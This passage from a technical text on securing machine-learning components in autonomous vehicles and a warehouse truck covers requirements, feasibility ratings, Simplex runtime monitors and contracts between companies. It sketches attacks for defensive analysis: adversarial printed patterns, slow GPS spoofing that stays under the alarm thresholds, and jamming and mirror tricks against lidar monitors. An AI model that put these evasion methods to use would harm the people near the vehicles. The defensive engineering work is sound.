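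Hawkins then translates these into a figure that developers can use during training, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The detector must reach 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which make 1,728 possible combinations. In the example, the chosen model maintained its score at haze levels up to 0.5, so its developers know roughly where it stops being reliable.

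Even so, one of the example requirements is ambiguous. It states that the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99%" where none exists. This could mean that the detector must be right in more than 99% of such images, or that it may report false signs as long as it is less than 99% sure of them.

The disturbances in Hawkins's list are natural, and adding "adversarial stickers" would not be enough to cover deliberate ones, because an average detection rate can be high even when one attack always succeeds. If 99 patterns have no effect and one hides the person every time, the average is 99%, but an attacker will use the one that works. The threshold must therefore apply to the detection rate for the worst pattern anyone finds.

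Testers cannot try every pattern, so the requirement also has to state how hard they must search, for example 10,000 attempts with full access to the weights. An attacker who searches harder may still find a pattern that works against a model that passed.

### Nine requirements for a road-type detector

The hands-off driving example shows how an ordinary safety analysis can leave out attackers. Abbaspour and colleagues derive nine requirements for the model that must recognise permitted motorways from a less specific one, to confirm the car's location with diverse sensing.

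| No. | Requirement, shortened | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combine GPS, camera and radar to confirm the location | The original requirement |
| 2 | Lose less than 1% accuracy with GPS errors of up to 5 m, moderate camera noise and light to moderate bad weather | Robustness |
| 3 | Classify at least 99% correctly, with at most one false classification in ten hours | Reliability |
| 4 | Keep accuracy within 2% across regions and in wet and dry conditions | Fairness |
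| 5 | Compute a confidence score five times a second; below 0.80, request a safe state within 100 ms | Hazard analysis |
| 6 | Check sensors every ten minutes; recalibrate or switch sensors if the camera is off by 2 pixels or GPS by 10 m | Known weaknesses |
| 7 | Alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h if the position drifts more than 3 m in 30 seconds | Known weaknesses |
| 8 | Combine sensor data ten times a second; adjust if one sensor is silent for 200 ms, and slow down if confidence stays low | Measures in the car |
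| 9 | Synchronise the map every 24 hours; otherwise require a new update or an offline map with at least 95% overlap | Measures outside the car |

Abbaspour and colleagues present the list as a proof of concept. Most of the requirements have the numbers a tester needs, though the third contradicts itself if every result counts as a classification. At five results a second, ten hours of driving produce 180,000 results. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors, but the second half of the requirement allows only one.

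Nothing in the list requires the map to be authentic or covers an attacker who falsifies the GPS position. Suppose an attacker shifts the position by 8 metres over two minutes. That is 2 metres every 30 seconds, too slow to trigger requirement 7, and the total stays below the 10-metre limit in requirement 6. But it exceeds the 5-metre accuracy that requirement 2 guarantees. The camera and radar might not reveal the error either, because the road in the original hazard looks like a motorway.

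Two of the requirements could be rewritten to cover these attacks, again with invented numbers:

- **Requirement 2:** *When someone shifts the GPS position by up to 50 metres, in any direction and at up to 5 metres per second, the module shall not classify any other road in the test set as a permitted motorway for longer than one second.*
- **Requirement 9:** *The module shall install a map only if its signature matches the map provider's public key and it is newer than the installed map. If the provider has not confirmed the map within the last 24 hours, the car shall not offer hands-off driving.*

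Engineers can test the first requirement by replaying recorded drives and searching for the shift that causes the longest error. The second requirement drops the exception for a 95% overlap because a forged map could match the offline copy almost everywhere and still mislabel the one road that matters. It lets an attacker disable the function by blocking the provider's messages, but the driver can still steer the car.

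### Classes of security requirement

The examples so far belong to a wider set of requirements for an AI component. The table lists seven classes of these requirements, with invented examples from the truck.

| Class | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of data and weights | Install only signed, newer weights; train only on images that match their recorded checksums | Alter one bit of a package and one training image |
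| Input checks | Reject images that are too dark, frozen or more than 0.2 seconds old | Cover the lens; resend an old image |
| Bounded behaviour under stated disturbances | Detect people near printed patterns up to A3 size | Search for the worst pattern |
| Authenticated outputs | The planner accepts a list of people only with a valid authentication code and a new sequence number | Forge a list; resend a genuine one |
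| Time limits | The brakes respond within 0.33 seconds of a scanner detection, including all security checks | Measure with the processor fully loaded |
| Logging | Record the model version, rejected messages and emergency stops where the model's computer cannot alter them | Stage an attack and reconstruct it from the log |
| Safe response to a detected attack | Slow to a gradual stop | Trigger the alarm while a loaded truck is turning |

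Bounded behaviour is the only requirement that depends on how well the model has learned its task. Developers can meet the other requirements with conventional software and procedures, which are much easier to check. Hawkins's detector, for instance, has a separate step that rejects images with too little light or too much noise before they reach the model, and a rejected image can trigger a safe state.

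An authentication code is a short tag that only someone with the secret key can compute. It shows that a list came from the camera model's computer and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the list is correct. If the poster has fooled the model, the planner will receive a properly authenticated list with a person missing.

A supplier who sells the camera model to many customers may not know which of these requirements apply. Krzeszewski (2025) reports plans for guidance on components whose developers have only partial information about the final system, in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*. Work on the new edition was due to start in 2026 and take at least three years. In the meantime, suppliers have to write down their assumptions about the system and agree with each customer, in the contract, who is responsible for each requirement.

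### When safety and security conflict

Security checks take time, and a moving truck covers ground while they run. With the 4-metre stopping zone, the truck can stop in time only if

3 × t + 3² / (2 × 1.5) ≤ 4

where t is the delay in seconds before the brakes act. The braking itself takes 3 metres, so t can be at most 0.33 seconds. The brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond, which leaves 0.13 seconds for every check between the scanner and the brakes. If authentication takes 0.2 seconds, the stopping distance grows to 4.2 metres, and the truck reaches a person 4 metres away at about 0.8 metres per second. The team could speed up the check or extend the zone, but it could also lower the truck's top speed to 2.9 metres per second, which brings the stopping distance back under 4 metres.

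Vehicle designers have long faced this problem. Papadimitratos, Calandriello and colleagues (2008), in *Impact of Vehicular Communications Security on Transportation Safety*, concluded that secured messages between vehicles could serve safety as well as unsecured ones, given enough processing power. For networks inside a vehicle, *Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems* (2020) found that designing for security and timing together was much more likely to satisfy both. In some cases no design satisfied both, because the standard vehicle network carries only short messages at a limited rate.

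Engineers can also authenticate only some messages. In a simulation from *Integrating Security in Resource-Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), an attacker took complete control of a car's steering and speed when its messages had no authentication. Authenticating some of them kept control much closer to normal during the attack, with an average of 10% more network load and 1.5% more processor load.

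A system that can tolerate an occasional missed deadline has more room for security. *REPOSE* (Banerjee and Hasan, 2026) added security operations to control systems that were already using 80% of the processor's time. The overhead was 29% when every deadline was strict and 0.06% when the system could miss a limited number. The truck's planner can probably cope with one late list of people, but a late brake command could be dangerous. The team might therefore let the brake controller obey any stop request immediately and require authentication only for requests to release the brakes. An attacker could then stop the truck at any time but could not keep it moving.

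Responding to an attack can itself be dangerous. If the truck disconnects the camera model's computer as soon as it detects a possible intrusion, the planner loses its list of people, perhaps while the truck is moving at full speed. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proposes a method for choosing between responses that counts the physical harm each response may cause separately from the harm the attack may cause. It does not claim that the chosen response is always safe. For the truck, slowing down before disconnecting the computer would reduce both kinds of harm.

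Safety procedures can help an attacker too. *Safety Graph* (2026) models an industrial reactor where the safety procedure requires operators to inspect the controller's program from an engineering workstation after a fault. An attacker who is already in the network can cause the fault, wait for the operators to bring the workstation online, and then use it to continue the attack. The paper recommends keeping the workstation offline unless additional network controls protect it. The truck's team should check whether a technician's laptop gives an attacker the same opportunity after an emergency stop.

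### How quickly feasibility ratings go out of date

A feasibility rating describes the effort an attack takes today, and for attacks on models that effort can fall suddenly. Suppose the printed pattern at first takes an expert six months and confidential access to the weights. The total is 17 + 6 + 7 + 1 + 0 = 31, so feasibility is very low and the risk value is 2. Then someone publishes a tool that makes patterns against similar models. A proficient user now needs a week and no inside knowledge, so the total falls to 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5 and the risk value rises to 5, even though the truck hasn't changed.

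Breier and Hou found the same effect in hardware. They rated an attack that uses electromagnetic pulses to disturb a chip while it verifies an update. The attack scored 27 (very low feasibility) for the first attacker, but 11 (high feasibility) for someone with a spare unit who follows the published method. The points for time exaggerate this drop, since they rise from 4 for one month to 17 for six.

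In the vehicle study *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) reached a similar conclusion about inside knowledge. The rating rose from low to high once the attack no longer required such knowledge. They also point out that the standard calculation gave the same risk value to attacks that the vehicle's monitors detected at very different rates. They suggest reducing the risk value for attacks that monitors are likely to detect, which is reasonable only if the vehicle can still prevent the harm after the alarm.

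Other researchers doubt that one number can measure an attacker's effort. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured attacks on models for autonomous vehicles and concluded that engineers have to interpret four separate values. *FRAME* (2025) adds an attack's measured success rate to its feasibility and impact. The success rate would help in assessing the poster, since a pattern that is easy to print but works once in a thousand attempts is less of a threat than one that works every time.

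The ratings also depend on who assigns them and how. Benyahya and colleagues criticise existing methods for relying heavily on experts without indicating how objective the result is. Marques and colleagues took feasibility from a public catalogue of attacks and got a risk value of 3 for the forged headlamp message, whereas the standard gives 4.

The ratings can still help decide what to fix first. But they are a poor reason for leaving out a requirement when someone could die, because a very low rating is a claim that the component resists attack. Breier and Hou propose assuming no such resistance until there is evidence for it, and rating each attack as if the attacker were repeating a known method. They wrote the rule for hardware, but it suits models at least as well. The truck's team would rate the poster as if the tool for making it already existed, and reopen the analysis whenever someone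 publishes an attack on a similar model.

Repeating the analysis by hand is slow, but software can now do part of it. In *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use language models to build attack trees from descriptions of a vehicle's components. In four automotive projects, their system identified 11 attack paths that penetration tests confirmed and the companies then fixed. Frequent reruns can keep the risk ratings current, but the system still bases the risk level on the most feasible path, so the question of how to measure an attacker's effort remains unresolved.

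## Limiting what a failed or compromised model can do

If the scanner and brake controller can stop the truck even when the camera model's list is empty, a wrong list does less harm, and the engineers don't have to prove that the model resists every attack. The table shows five ways to set such limits.

| Measure | Example in the truck | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the model's authority | The list of people can lower the speed but never raise it above the aisle's limit | The truck keeps to the limit even when the model correctly reports an empty aisle |
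| Separate the model from other components | The camera model runs on its own computer and cannot reach the scanner's settings | More hardware, or less processor time for the model |
| Check its outputs | The planner rejects a list in which someone has moved five metres between two images | The truck slows down whenever the check rejects a correct list |
| Add a different means of detection | The scanner stops the truck without using the list | The truck also stops for pallets |
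| Provide a safe fallback | The truck makes a gradual stop when no valid list arrives | Work stops, and the truck may block an aisle |

### Separation and output checks

Separation has to cover memory, processor time and the network. Memory protection stops a compromised camera model from overwriting the planner's data, and a fixed time budget stops it from delaying the brake controller by using up the processor. A network filter can restrict the camera model's computer to sending lists of people to the planner, so an intruder on that computer can't send the scanner a new stopping zone.

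The loss of performance can itself affect safety. Suppose that reserving processor time for the brake controller cuts the camera model's rate from ten images a second to five. The tracker takes 0.4 seconds instead of 0.2 to accept a new person, and at 3 metres per second the truck travels 1.2 metres in that time instead of 0.6. A separate computer avoids the extra delay but costs more and drains the battery faster.

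Even perfect separation lets through a well-formed list with a person missing, so engineers add checks. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) combines two. One repeatedly computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's files to reveal tampering, and the other compares the vehicle's behaviour with a model of normal driving. If either check detects a problem, a trusted backup module takes over. On a test vehicle, the checks detected a blinded depth camera and altered perception software. But a poster that hides a person may trigger neither check, leaving the backup inactive. The poster doesn't change the files, and the resulting list may look like that of an ordinary empty aisle.

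Checking proposals one at a time is less safe when the planner can keep trying. Suppose a learned planner proposes paths until a statistical test accepts one, and the test wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe paths. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every proposal is unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the chance of accepting an unsafe path is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, within ten attempts, and 92% within fifty. Ordinary retrying can cause this even if the planner isn't malicious.

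The remedy is to work out the full set of safe actions, such as "any speed up to 1.5 metres per second in this lane", without relying on the planner, and to carry out only proposals within it. Wan and colleagues prove that the bound on the risk then stays the same whichever model makes the proposals, even if an attacker has replaced it. A supplier could therefore retrain the planner without repeating the safety argument. The remaining risk comes from errors in estimating the system's situation, computing the safe set and designing the fallback. The proof requires that the model has no other way to control the vehicle, so it wouldn't hold for the truck if the planner's computer could change the stopping zone.

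### The Simplex architecture

The scanner and brake controller are a basic form of the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. The architecture pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one. A safety monitor switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could no longer recover it. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the purpose is to constrain what the learned controller may do, not to make it verifiable.

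The monitor must brake early enough for the truck to stop before it reaches an obstacle. At 3 metres per second the truck needs 3.6 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the truck may cover another 0.3 metres before the next check, so the monitor must brake when an obstacle is 3.9 metres away. If the floor may be wet and the engineers can guarantee a deceleration of only 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance becomes 5.1 metres and the monitor must brake at 5.4 metres, although on most days the truck would stop much sooner.

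A Simplex system can give its complex controller only as much freedom as the proven recovery region of its simple controller allows. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) developed a less conservative way to calculate that region for mobile robots. Their design stayed safe when they injected faults and when a learned controller drove. Safety filters are an alternative that corrects individual commands instead of switching controllers, but Jäger and colleagues point out that they can cause chattering, a rapid switching back and forth between commands.

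### Guaranteed detection with a laser

A monitor has to detect obstacles before it can brake for them. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends the Simplex idea to obstacle detection. Its monitor determines only whether something solid is in the way and how far away it is. It doesn't classify the object, because a car has to avoid hitting it, whatever it is.

The monitor uses a geometric algorithm with no trained model. The laser sends out a stack of beams at different angles. On level ground, a line between the points where two neighbouring beams land is level. If the upper beam hits an upright surface instead, the line tilts. The algorithm registers an obstacle when the tilt changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair of beams to the next.

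The beams spread apart with distance, so a low obstacle far away may fall between two of them. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) derives a simple bound for this effect. The algorithm always detects an obstacle of height h at distance x if

h ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the laser and the algorithm's settings. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the guarantee to an air taxi.

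The bound also limits the safe speed. Let D be the distance at which the monitor is certain to detect the lowest obstacle that matters, minus a safety margin. With a delay L before braking and a deceleration a, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

This is the stopping-distance formula solved for speed. Suppose, for illustration, that the truck's scanner has several stacked beams and, at a distance of x metres, always detects obstacles at least 0.05x + 0.1 metres high. A person lying on the floor, 25 centimetres high, is then certain to be detected only within 3 metres. With the truck's brakes (L = 0.2 seconds, a = 1.5 metres per second squared), the safe speed is 2.7 metres per second, so 3 metres per second would be too fast to protect someone who has fallen.

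In the *Perception Simplex* simulations, the lowest obstacle was the rear of another car, 0.75 metres above the ground. For this height, the formula gave a speed limit of 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 km/h. The laser had a range of 100 metres, but this limit implies that detection was guaranteed only up to about 21 metres. There were 2,400 simulated runs. Below the speed limit, a monitored car whose model had missed an obstacle did as well as one that braked fully from the start.

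The calculation assumed a delay of 0.01 seconds, although the measured worst-case times of the monitor's two steps add up to 0.048 seconds. Correcting this lowers the limit only to 17.4 metres per second. Waiting for the next laser scan can lower it more, to about 14 metres per second if scans are half a second apart.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues also tested the algorithm on recordings of real traffic from 16 scenes. An automatic comparison suggested that it had missed 163 of 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. After inspecting these cases by hand, they attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to an obstacle that the algorithm had detected in two pieces, which left no missed obstacles. This is encouraging, but they judged the doubtful cases themselves, and all the scenes were recorded in clear weather. They estimate that haze cuts the laser's range tenfold and dense fog cuts it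 a hundredfold.

The monitor also has a gap by design, because it brakes only for obstacles that the model has missed. If the model has detected an obstacle, the monitor does not intervene, even if a collision follows. The paper notes that hitting a deer, for example, may be better than swerving into other cars. It also cites the Uber crash in Tempe as one of the fatal crashes that motivate the design. But the Uber car detected the pedestrian early and tracked her until the impact, so this monitor might not have intervened. The truck's scanner does not have this gap because it does not use the list, but for the same reason it stops the truck more often than necessary.

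### Letting the monitor use the model's outputs

The monitor could avoid some needless stops if it used the models' outputs. For example, when the truck turns, its scanner may detect a rack beside the lane and stop the truck. The positioning model could identify which scanner returns come from racks on the map, and the monitor could ignore those. But if the position is wrong, the monitor may mistake a person for a rack and ignore them. Designers of safety monitors have traditionally avoided this risk by keeping unverified outputs out of the monitor.

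In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues let information flow both ways between the model and the monitor under stated conditions. When the model's plan is unsafe, the monitor sends back the constraint it violates, such as the position of an obstacle, and the model plans again. If the new plan is still unsafe, the monitor carries out its own safe action. Their first theorem states that the action carried out always satisfies the constraints, assuming that the monitor never approves an unsafe action and that the system starts in a state from which the monitor can keep it safe. Given the first assumption, retrying does no harm because the monitor would reject any unsafe plan.

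The monitor may also use the output of a function that is independent of the one it monitors. Bansal and colleagues call two functions independent if no directed path in the dependency graph leads from either one to the other. In the truck, the monitored function is the camera model's detection of people. The positioning model is independent of it because neither model uses the other's output.

The earlier example had two faulty inputs. A wrong position makes the planner fail with probability f1 = 0.1, and an incomplete list does so with probability f2 = 0.5. When the monitor uses the position, it inherits the positioning fault with probability f3 = 0.2. If both inputs are faulty, the results are as follows.

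| Design | Probability of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | f1 + f2 − f1 f2 | 0.55 |
| Isolated monitor | f1 | 0.10 |
| Monitor that uses the position | f1 + f2 f3 − f1 f2 f3 | 0.19 |

An isolated monitor catches every missed person, so only a wrong position can still cause a failure. If the monitor uses the position, it can inherit the positioning fault and fail to catch a missed person, which adds a failure path with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Combining this with the 0.1 from the position itself gives a failure probability of 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19.

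The second theorem covers the case in which only the camera model fails. The position is then correct, so the monitor inherits no fault and the probability of failure is zero with either type of monitor. The third theorem covers the case in which both inputs are faulty. The shared design is then never safer than the isolated one and never less safe than having no monitor.

### Outputs from upstream

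The fourth theorem rules out monitor inputs that come from any function upstream of the monitored one. Suppose a program adjusts the brightness of images before they reach the camera model, and the monitor uses the same adjusted images to tell a hanging plastic curtain from a solid object. If the program makes the images too bright, the camera model may miss a person, and the monitor may mistake the scanner's return from that person for a curtain.

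With an isolated monitor, the probability of failure is zero, whatever caused the camera model to miss the person. With the shared images, the probability is f2 × f3 = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 once the fault has reached the camera model. One fault has then disabled both the function and its safeguard, which the isolated monitor was meant to prevent. The ban on loops in the graph also rules out functions downstream of the monitored one.

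The paper's conclusion that using an independent output introduces no new failure modes is too strong. If a wrong position alone never makes the planner fail (f1 = 0), the isolated monitor always prevents a failure when both inputs are faulty, but the monitor that uses the position allows one with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

Wan and colleagues use a different test, based on what the borrowed output can change. The output is harmless if it can only reduce the set of permitted actions, but dangerous if it can waive a check. By this test, the truck's monitor may use the camera model's list as an additional reason to brake. It may not use the position as a reason to ignore the scanner unless the engineers can show that the result stays safe whatever position the model reports. This test is stricter than the one in *Synergistic Simplex* and seems the better default where attacks are a concern.

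### What the simulations tested

Bansal and colleagues evaluated most of their design in the driving simulator CARLA, where a car approached a parked obstacle. They recorded the driving commands from runs without an obstacle and replayed them, so the car behaved as if its model had missed the obstacle. In this test, the monitor used the model's lane boundaries. For an obstacle in the next lane, the monitor released the accelerator instead of braking hard. Each design completed ten runs in each situation.

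| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane | Average time of completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Isolated monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Monitor that uses the lanes | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Lane information made the car much more useful without causing a collision. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither monitored design completed the route, because each run ended once the car stopped.

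The CARLA model couldn't accept constraints from the monitor, so the replanning tests used a second simulator, nuPlan. There the car completed 29 of 39 routes (74%) despite a missed obstacle in its lane, because its planner sometimes changed lanes early enough. The two directions of communication have never run together in one system.

These results support the claim about availability more than the claim about safety. All the CARLA runs took place in daylight and clear weather, with no other traffic. More importantly, the authors assumed that lane detection was always correct and never tested the case in which both functions are wrong, which is the only case where the formulas predict that the shared design is less safe.

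### Shared causes and moving people

Under the definition of independence, two models can count as independent even if they share a cause of failure. For example, the truck's positioning model and camera model use images from the same camera. Even if engineers add the camera to the graph with an arrow to each model, there is no path from one model to the other, so the models count as independent. But a dirty lens, like a faulty upstream function, could make both fail.

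The simulated car has the same weakness inside its network, TransFuser++, which Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) introduced in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*. Lane detection and obstacle detection share the encoder, which converts sensor data into internal features, so a fault or planted trigger in the encoder could affect both. A stricter definition would also exclude functions with a common ancestor in the graph, or require evidence that the ancestor can't make both fail.

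To see how much this matters in the truck example, suppose again that the position is wrong 1% of the time and the list is incomplete 2% of the time.

- **Independent faults:** Both inputs are faulty 0.02% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.001 with an isolated monitor and 0.001018 if the monitor uses the position, an increase of less than 2%.
- **A shared cause:** If the list is incomplete every time the position is wrong, the shared design fails at a rate of 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.0019, almost twice the rate of the isolated one.
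- **An attack:** If an attacker can make both inputs faulty at will, the shared design fails in 19% of attempts, compared with 10% for the isolated one.

The theorems hold in all three cases because each gives the probability of failure once particular functions have failed. They set no limit on how often an attacker can make two functions fail together. A team that wants to share outputs needs separate evidence of how often this can happen, such as an analysis of everything the two functions have in common.

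The guarantee also assumes that all obstacles are static. Bansal and colleagues note that it still holds for obstacles moving away, as on a motorway with separated carriageways, but people in a warehouse walk in every direction. Suppose a worker looking at a clipboard walks towards the truck at 1.5 metres per second and enters the 4-metre stopping zone. The truck starts braking 0.2 seconds later but is still moving at about 1.8 metres per second when it reaches the worker. It could stop in time only if it were travelling at about 2 metres per second or less, compared with 3.2 for a worker standing still.

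### Attacks on the monitor

*Perception Simplex* and *Synergistic Simplex* assume that the sensors work correctly, and Bansal, Kim and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks with false laser signals. An attacker who knows that the laser scanner is the truck's last safeguard has good reason to target it.

One method is jamming, in which the attacker fires laser pulses much faster than the sensor does, so that false returns overwhelm the real ones. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the measured points become nearly random noise, and earlier countermeasures could not prevent serious consequences such as missed pedestrians. A geometric guarantee is useless when the measurements are random, so the truck's monitor should treat implausible scanner data as a failure and stop the truck.

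Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, deceived the laser sensor of a real test vehicle using ordinary mirrors, which cost about $60 and require no electronics. A mirror can hide an object by deflecting the beams away from it, or create a phantom obstacle by reflecting them onto something else. In their experiments, a phantom triggered emergency braking. In the warehouse, the phantom is probably the easier attack, because hiding a person would require putting a mirror between that person and the truck, and the truck's sensors might detect the mirror's frame.

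Using the scanner for other tasks gives an attacker more to gain from deceiving it. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that injects false laser signals to mislead vehicles that use a laser to estimate their position. The attack also worked indoors. The truck's positioning model uses the camera and wheel rotation. If the supplier switched it to the scanner, one attack could falsify both the position and the monitor's measurements. As a defence, the paper proposes comparing the estimated position with motion sensors inside the vehicle, which outside laser signals can't influence.

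### Needless stops

If a monitor stops the truck at every doubtful measurement, an attacker can easily halt work in the warehouse. Even without an attacker, needless stops are a problem because people tend to weaken a safeguard that keeps interrupting them. A warehouse manager might shorten the scanner's stopping zone, much as Uber delayed its car's emergency braking because of false alarms.

Better software can't remove all needless stops. Suppose a pallet and a crouching worker at the edge of the lane produce identical scanner returns, and the truck may pass the pallet at full speed but not the worker. Wan and colleagues prove that

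α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the probability that the monitor wrongly lets the truck pass the worker at full speed, and β is the probability that it needlessly slows the truck for the pallet. The term δ measures how well the available data distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). With identical returns, δ is 0. If the monitor slows for only 5% of the pallets, it also lets the truck pass at least 95% of the workers at full speed.

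The engineers can accept the needless stops, add a sensor that distinguishes people from pallets, or change the warehouse so that pallets never stand at the edge of the lane. If the new sensor raised δ to 0.9, both error rates could fall to 5% under the formula. A heat sensor might achieve this, but it would also give an attacker another sensor to deceive.

### When stopping is unsafe

All these designs rely on stopping as the safe response, but stopping isn't always safe. An air taxi can't stop in mid-air, and a patient may need the drug that an infusion pump is delivering. Even a stationary road vehicle can cause harm. Shepardson (2026), in *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, U.S. says*, reports that the head of the US road safety regulator wrote to the industry in July about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services,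 including some that blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters.

The truck might stop in front of a fire exit or under a fire door that has to close, and an attacker could use a mirror to choose the spot. The engineers should therefore examine each place where the truck could stop as a possible hazard, and assume that someone may make it stop there at the worst moment.

The truck could instead drive to a safer place, such as a parking bay, but for that it needs its positioning model and planner, which may have failed. A simpler option is to creep forward at 0.5 metres per second until it is clear of the exit, with the scanner still able to stop it. At that speed it needs less than 20 centimetres to stop. If the scanner has failed, even creeping is unsafe, and someone must be able to release the brakes and push the truck aside.

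The right response depends on the place as well as the fault. The monitor's supplier can build in a full stop, a slow crawl and a manual release, but only the people who run the warehouse know where a full stop could block a fire exit.

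## Dividing duties among supplier, integrator and operator

The warehouse operator knows where the fire exits are but not how the camera model works, and the model's supplier may never have seen the warehouse. The integrator, which assembles the truck, knows the truck's stopping distance but often can't inspect the model because the supplier keeps the weights secret. Even with the weights, the integrator could not tell from them which people the model will miss.

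Each company therefore needs facts that only another company has. A supplier that doesn't know the model will slow a truck has no reason to test for crouching workers, and the integrator has no reason to restrict the night shift if it doesn't know that the supplier tested only in daylight.

### A contract for the person detector

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component promises, provided that stated conditions on its surroundings hold. To define it precisely, call a complete record of what the component and its surroundings do over time a "run". A contract is a pair (A, G). A is the set of runs in which the surroundings meet the conditions, and G is the set of runs in which the component keeps its promise. If M is the set of runs that can occur with the component in place, the component fulfils the contract when

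M ∩ A ⊆ G

The contract's promise applies only when its conditions are met. A component that causes an accident when they are not met has still fulfilled the contract.

A trained model will sometimes fail even under the right conditions, so its contract needs a permitted failure rate p:

P(G | A) ≥ 1 − p

The parties must also agree on how to sample situations from A. A supplier that measures the rate mostly in empty aisles at noon can satisfy the formula while showing little about the rate during a crowded night shift.

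A contract for the truck's person detector might contain the following terms, all of them invented.

| Term | Value | Who ensures it |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting (assumed) | 150 to 2,000 lux at floor level | Operator |
| Camera (assumed) | The specified camera, 1.8 metres above the floor, ten images a second | Integrator |
| Range (assumed) | The person comes into view at least 12 metres ahead | Integrator, with lower speed limits at blind corners |
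| Speed (assumed) | At most 3 metres per second | Integrator |
| Disturbances (assumed) | No hostile object except flat printed patterns up to A3 size | Operator |
| Miss rate (promised) | In at most 1% of approaches, even with the worst pattern found, the model fails to list the person in three consecutive images before the truck is 4 metres away | Supplier |
| Response time (promised) | Each list reaches the planner within 0.15 seconds of the image | Supplier |

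The last column matters most for security. An attacker who can't fool the model may be able to break one of its assumptions instead, for example by switching off the aisle lights over the building's network. The lighting condition therefore needs the same protection as any other safety-relevant setting, and someone must be responsible for providing it.

### When two contracts fit together

Two contracts compose if each component's assumptions follow from the other component's promise and from conditions that hold anyway. With E for the conditions in the warehouse, the two tests are

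E and G₁ ⇒ A₂

E and G₂ ⇒ A₁

If both hold, the pair has a contract of its own, which assumes E and promises both G₁ and G₂.

Suppose the planner's contract guarantees that the truck will stop before it reaches a listed person if that person is at least 3.6 metres away when the list arrives. The detector lists people before the truck is 4 metres away, but the list can be 0.15 seconds old on arrival, and the truck covers 45 centimetres in that time. The person may then be only 3.55 metres away when the planner receives the list, and the truck would still be moving at about 0.4 metres per second when it reached them. Each contract looks reasonable by itself, but together they don't guarantee that the truck stops in time. Reducing the maximum delay to 0.13 seconds would solve the problem, and so would detecting people by 4.1 metres.

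The argument can also become circular. The detector's contract assumes that the truck keeps to 3 metres per second, and the planner's contract might guarantee that speed only if the lists arrive on time. The reasoning is still sound if the truck starts from a standstill and each guarantee depends only on what the other component did earlier. If each guarantee depends on what the other component is doing at the same moment, both can fail together without either component breaking its contract.

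When components are combined, their failure rates add up. If the detector fails to meet its guarantee in at most 1% of approaches, and the planner fails to meet its own in at most 0.1% of the approaches where its assumptions hold, then at least one guarantee fails in at most 1.1% of approaches. This bound holds even if the failures are not independent, so it is safer than multiplying probabilities.

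Contracts also show when one component can replace another. A component with the contract (A′, G′) can take the place of one with (A, G) if

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G

The new component must not depend on stronger assumptions or provide weaker guarantees than the old one. A new version of the detector that misses half as many people but needs more light, at least 300 lux, fails this test and could perform worse than the old version in a dim aisle.

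### How an unstated assumption becomes nobody's duty

The detector's contract doesn't cover dirt on the camera lens. The supplier tested with clean lenses and assumed the operator would wipe them. The integrator expected the model to reject blurred images. The operator follows the truck's manual, which doesn't mention the camera. If the truck hits someone because the lens is dirty, all three companies can show that they did what they agreed to do.

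In terms of the formula, the real assumption was "A and a clean lens", but the integrator checked only A. A security assumption can go unchecked in the same way. The supplier may assume that outsiders cannot reach the cable between the camera and its computer, while the integrator runs that cable through an unlocked service hatch.

The first Ariane 5 rocket, which ran conventional software, broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement, used software from Ariane 4. The software failed when it tried to convert a value related to horizontal velocity to a 16-bit number and the value was too large. The backup unit failed in the same way. The developers had left the conversion unprotected because the value could not have grown that large on Ariane 4. The inquiry board found that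 the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification. If the old limit had been documented as an assumption, someone could have compared it with the new trajectory.

A supplier can't list every assumption, since it doesn't notice many of them. The integrator can find more by asking what stayed constant in all the supplier's tests and by running its own tests just outside the stated conditions. It can also require the model's software to report when an assumption fails, for example by measuring the blur in each image, so that the planner slows the truck.

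### Components developed out of context

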